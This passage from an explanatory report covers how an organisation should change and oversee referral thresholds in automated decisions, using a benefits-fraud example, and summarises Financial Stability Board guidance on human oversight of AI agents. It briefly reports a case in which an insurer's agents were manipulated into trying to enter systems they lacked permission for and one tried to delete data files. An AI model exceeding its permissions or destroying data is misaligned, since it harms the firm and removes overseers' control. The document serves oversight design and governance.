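2. Replay past cases. The stored scores show exactly how many would have taken a different route. They don't show how many of those were harmful, which has to come from samples below the threshold.
3. Estimate the reviewers' workload, on the busiest days as well as on average.
4. Check the effect on each group, for wrongful refusals as well as referrals.
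5. Get approval from the owner, after someone outside the requesting team has repeated the calculations. The owner also sets the results that will trigger a reversal, before anyone knows what the results are.
6. Run the new threshold in parallel. The software records where it would send each live case, while the old threshold still decides.
7. Release the change to a share of cases, chosen at random.
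8. Watch the measures chosen in advance.
9. Reverse or confirm the change by a fixed date.

Parallel running can expose a software fault or a change in the mix of claims since the replay. It can't show how reviewers will cope with the new workload, because they are still receiving the old one.

The staged release can mislead in the same way. Suppose the office applies a threshold of 0.05 to a tenth of claims and lets all the reviewers share the extra work. Referrals rise from 1,000 to 1,100 a day and the time per claim falls only from 4 minutes to 3 minutes 38 seconds, so the trial looks successful. But when the office applies the new threshold to all claims, reviewers have 2 minutes per claim and catch fewer harmful ones than before. To avoid this, the office has to assign a tenth of the reviewers to the trial along with a tenth of the claims.

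### A completed change record

This invented record covers a proposal to move the threshold from 0.10 to 0.05 in the 10,000-case example.

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Change | Referral threshold from 0.10 to 0.05, with the same model and staff |
| Requested by | Head of fraud analysis |
| Reason | Samples suggest that 150 harmful claims a day score below 0.10 and go straight to payment |
| Expected result | Reviewers catch 387 harmful claims a day instead of 324, if they still detect 90 per cent |
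| Costs assumed | £200 for each harmful claim paid and £200 for each wrongful refusal |
| Replay of 30 days | Referrals rise from 1,000 to 2,000 a day, and to 2,600 on the busiest day |
| Reviewer load | Time per claim falls from 4 minutes to 2, and to about 1.5 on the busiest day |
| Wrongful refusals | Expected to rise from 32 to 79 a day |
| Effects on groups | Referrals rise by 180 per cent for claimants under 25 and by 80 per cent for others |
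| Materiality | Material, because it crosses the limits for rerouted cases, wrongful refusals, groups and reviewer load |
| Approval | Director of benefit decisions approves a trial only, after an analyst from another team repeats the replay |
| Parallel run | Five days, with an average of 1,010 extra referrals a day |
| Staged release | A random tenth of claims and a tenth of the reviewers, for ten working days |
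| Limit for reversal | Reviewers catch fewer than 86 per cent of planted test claims |
| Result | Reviewers caught 70 of 100 test claims |
| Decision | Reversed. The threshold returns to 0.10, and experienced staff reopen every refusal from the trial |

The director approved a trial because nobody had measured how well reviewers performed in two minutes. The change adds about 47 wrongful refusals a day at £200 each, so reviewers have to catch about 47 more harmful claims to break even. That means catching 371 of the 430 referred, which gives the limit of 86 per cent. A detection rate of 70 per cent in a sample of 100 is far enough below the limit that chance is unlikely to explain it.

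The trial took a tenth of the claims for ten days, so it handled as many as the whole pipeline does in one ordinary day. It caught about 23 fewer harmful claims than the old threshold would have, and wrongly refused about 47 more people. A full release would have had the same effect every day. Reversing the setting doesn't undo the refusals, so the record includes reopening them. Reopening the roughly 380 refusals, at four minutes each, would take 38 per cent of a day's review time.

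The record also lets a critic dispute the figures. If a wrongful refusal costs £2,000 instead of £200, the extra refusals would cost about £93,000 a day, while even reviewers who caught every harmful claim would save only £21,200 more than they do now. In that case, the director should have rejected the proposal after the replay, without a trial.

### Graduated approval

Putting every small adjustment through this procedure would take up time that the office needs for larger changes. A graduated system has three levels:

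| Change | Who decides | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Routine, within a range approved in advance | An engineer | Logged, with a weekly list for the owner |
| Material | The owner | Independent check and the full procedure |
| Emergency | The duty manager | Takes effect at once and lapses after 72 hours unless the owner confirms it |

The owner can derive the range for routine changes from the materiality limits. With the earlier example limits of 10 per cent, the range runs from 0.097 to 0.13. It is lopsided because far more claims score just below 0.10 than just above it. Lowering the threshold by 0.003 sends 60 more people to reviewers, while raising it by 0.03 sends 90 fewer. A symmetric range of 0.10 plus or minus 0.02 would let an engineer add 400 referrals a day without asking. The range has to lapse whenever someone retrains the model.

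The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), a trade body, wants a similar distinction for financial firms. It argues that boards should concentrate on strategy, risk appetite and accountability instead of approving individual models, and that business teams could test and monitor low-risk uses without a separate risk team. That is reasonable for changes inside the range, but letting the business team decide which uses are low-risk would be a mistake, because the team benefits from a lighter procedure.

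The software should warn the owner a day before an emergency change lapses, in case the forged claims are still arriving. A second emergency change for the same problem should need the owner's approval, so that a duty manager can't keep a temporary threshold in place for months. The duty manager also needs authority to call in more reviewers or to refer only claims that resemble the forgeries, because lowering the threshold to 0.05 for everyone would double the queue during a fraud attack.

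### What the Financial Stability Board recommends

The FSB's June 2026 consultation draft gives the most detailed official advice on these controls for banks and insurers. It defines oversight as meaningful if people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. To provide the incentive, it suggests performance measures that reward the quality of a reviewer's decisions. It also proposes that staff who did not design or develop a system monitor it, and that firms document who is responsible at each stage.

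The draft recommends defining triggers for switching from one form of human oversight to another, based on performance measures or users' requests. Suppose an insurer's software settles 1,000 small claims a day by itself while staff check a sample. The insurer could decide that if accuracy in the sample falls below 95 per cent, staff must approve every claim until accuracy recovers. But if staff have time for only 200 claims a day, the other 800 will wait. The insurer would have to plan for this, perhaps by requiring approval only for the 200 largest claims. It would also need a higher standard for switching back, such as 97 per cent for two weeks, because with a single cut-off, small random changes in the sample's accuracy could switch the process back and forth every few days.

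The FSB suggests that firms detect rubber-stamping by analysing patterns in human decisions about AI agents and investigating people who consistently approve recommendations without changing them. It also suggests investigating overrides that may mean the agent is pursuing the wrong aims. Like a low override rate, these patterns only justify a closer look. Planted errors can show whether a reviewer is careless.

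For agents that handle money, the draft recommends human approval or authorisation by two people for transactions above a set value. It also suggests denying agents direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to carry out the transaction. Firms should record which tools and data an agent uses, because an agent that starts to read customer records it doesn't need may be exceeding its task.

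CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB strengthened its advice on agents in the final version, published on 15 October 2026. The FSB now advises firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and considers more intensive oversight critical in higher-risk uses. It also dropped the draft's suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", and warns instead that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways.

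The final report, as quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), adds that new tools or prompts can change an agent's actions and capabilities. Giving an agent a new tool therefore deserves the same materiality check as moving a threshold. In one of the report's case studies, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

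The practices are voluntary, and firms can adapt them to their size and risks. The *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026) by Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm, notes that the FSB will update them as necessary. They carry weight because financial authorities from many countries agreed on them, not because experiments have shown that a trigger or a second signature reduces errors. The firms themselves reported the benefits described in the case studies.

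### The handoff as a policy to optimise

Operations research, the mathematical study of how to run complex systems, treats the handoff as a policy that specifies what to do with each case given its score, the queue and the staff on duty. The threshold is only one part of that policy. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes escalation to a person as a control policy in its own right and argues that designers should plan the fallback in advance so that staff don't have to improvise one.

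Their scheme links each warning sign to an action. If a measure crosses a hard limit, the system narrows what the software may do. If the problem persists, the software reverts to a more cautious rule. If the risk stays high, a person must authorise actions before they take effect. In their supply-chain example, warning signs such as repeated capacity shortages make the software return to a simple, well-understood restocking rule, and a manager has to step in only if the trouble continues. Unlike in most of the designs above, the first response takes no reviewer time, which matters when reviewers are already overloaded.

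The limits themselves involve a trade-off between missed problems, false alarms, slow detection and reviewers' workload. For the benefits office, a simple version is to choose the threshold and staffing that minimise

**LM + WF + S,**

where M is the number of harmful claims that get through each day, F is the number of wrongful refusals and S is the cost of any extra staff. As before, L and W are the costs of each error. The table assumes that L is £200, that a four-minute review costs £9 and that reviewers wrongly refuse 5 per cent of honest claimants.

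| Policy | Harmful claims let through | Wrongful refusals | Daily cost if W is £0 | If W is £200 | If W is £2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, double the staff | 123 | 78.5 | **£34,000** | £49,000 | £191,000 |
| 0.05, current staff | 209 | 78.5 | £42,000 | £58,000 | £199,000 |
| 0.10, current staff | 186 | 32 | £37,000 | **£44,000** | £101,000 |
| 0.30, current staff | 282 | 8 | £56,000 | £58,000 | **£72,000** |

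An office that ignores wrongful refusals should double its staff and lower the threshold. If it counts each wrongful refusal as a £200 cost, it should keep its current staff and threshold, and at £2,000 it should raise the threshold to 0.30. Lowering the threshold with the current staff is never the best of these policies. The calculation leaves out the cost of delay. Including it would make the lower thresholds look worse.

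Optimisation makes it harder to avoid choosing W, but a person still has to choose it. Optimisation also complicates approval, because software that recalculated the best threshold every hour could produce 24 changes a day, too many for a director to consider individually. The owner would instead have to approve the formula, the costs in it and the range within which the threshold may move. Dai and colleagues propose something similar for whole systems, in which software gains more freedom only when each safety requirement has a measurable signal, a planned response and a named person to escalate to. Their paper presents a conceptual design, so it doesn't show how much such a policy would improve on a fixed threshold in a real office.

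### Paperwork, cost and automated monitoring

One objection is that these controls will turn into forms that people fill in without thinking. A legal commentary on Mondaq explains how this happens by separating three things that organisations tend to call a "control": a statement, such as "a person reviews every high-risk claim"; the mechanism that makes the statement true, including the reviewer's time, information and freedom to disagree; and evidence that the mechanism worked. An organisation can have the statement without the mechanism, or a signed approval that doesn't show what the signer knew at the time.

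The objection is fair, and it applies to a change record as much as it did to U.S. Bank's validation documents. The best protection is to require entries with results that could have been unfavorable and that someone else can reproduce. For example, "Reviewers caught 70 of 100 test claims" meets this requirement, unlike "the team considered the effect on reviewers."

Cost is a more serious problem for a small office. In the example, the planted errors and samples together take 560 minutes a day, or 14 per cent of review time. If reviewers had to fit this into their existing hours, they would have about 3 minutes 26 seconds for each ordinary claim. Based on the earlier curve of detection against time, they would miss about 11 more harmful claims a day, at a cost of £2,200. The office should therefore pay for 560 extra minutes, which would cost only £1,260. It would recover that money if it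 used what it learned to stop seven of the 186 harmful claims that now get through each day. It could also sample fewer claims below the threshold once it had a good estimate, and sample more again after a change to the model.

Some in the industry would go further and replace manual checks with automated ones. GFMA asked the FSB to avoid language that might require human oversight in every case. It argues that for low-risk and internal uses, automated alerts, independent tests and comparisons with other models may work better than manual steps that add nothing. Its members would save money if regulators agreed, but some evidence supports the argument. In Anthropic's experiment, the human testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated classifier missed, so using both would have added very little.

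That result comes from one task, in which the testers had little information that the classifier lacked. A benefits reviewer who can telephone an employer may learn things the model doesn't know. An automated monitor may also miss the same errors as the model if both learned from the same records, so their agreement would be little evidence that the model is right. Software is clearly better at counting, though, and people should not spend time calculating queue ages or minutes per case.

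Some regulators also seem doubtful about relying on a person at every step. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB consider retaining overall accountability more important. The FSB's draft accepts that machines may do most of the monitoring, provided that firms and individuals remain accountable. An accountable director still has to know which checks work. The simplest way to find out is to give the reviewers and the automated monitor the same planted errors and count how many each catches that the other misses.
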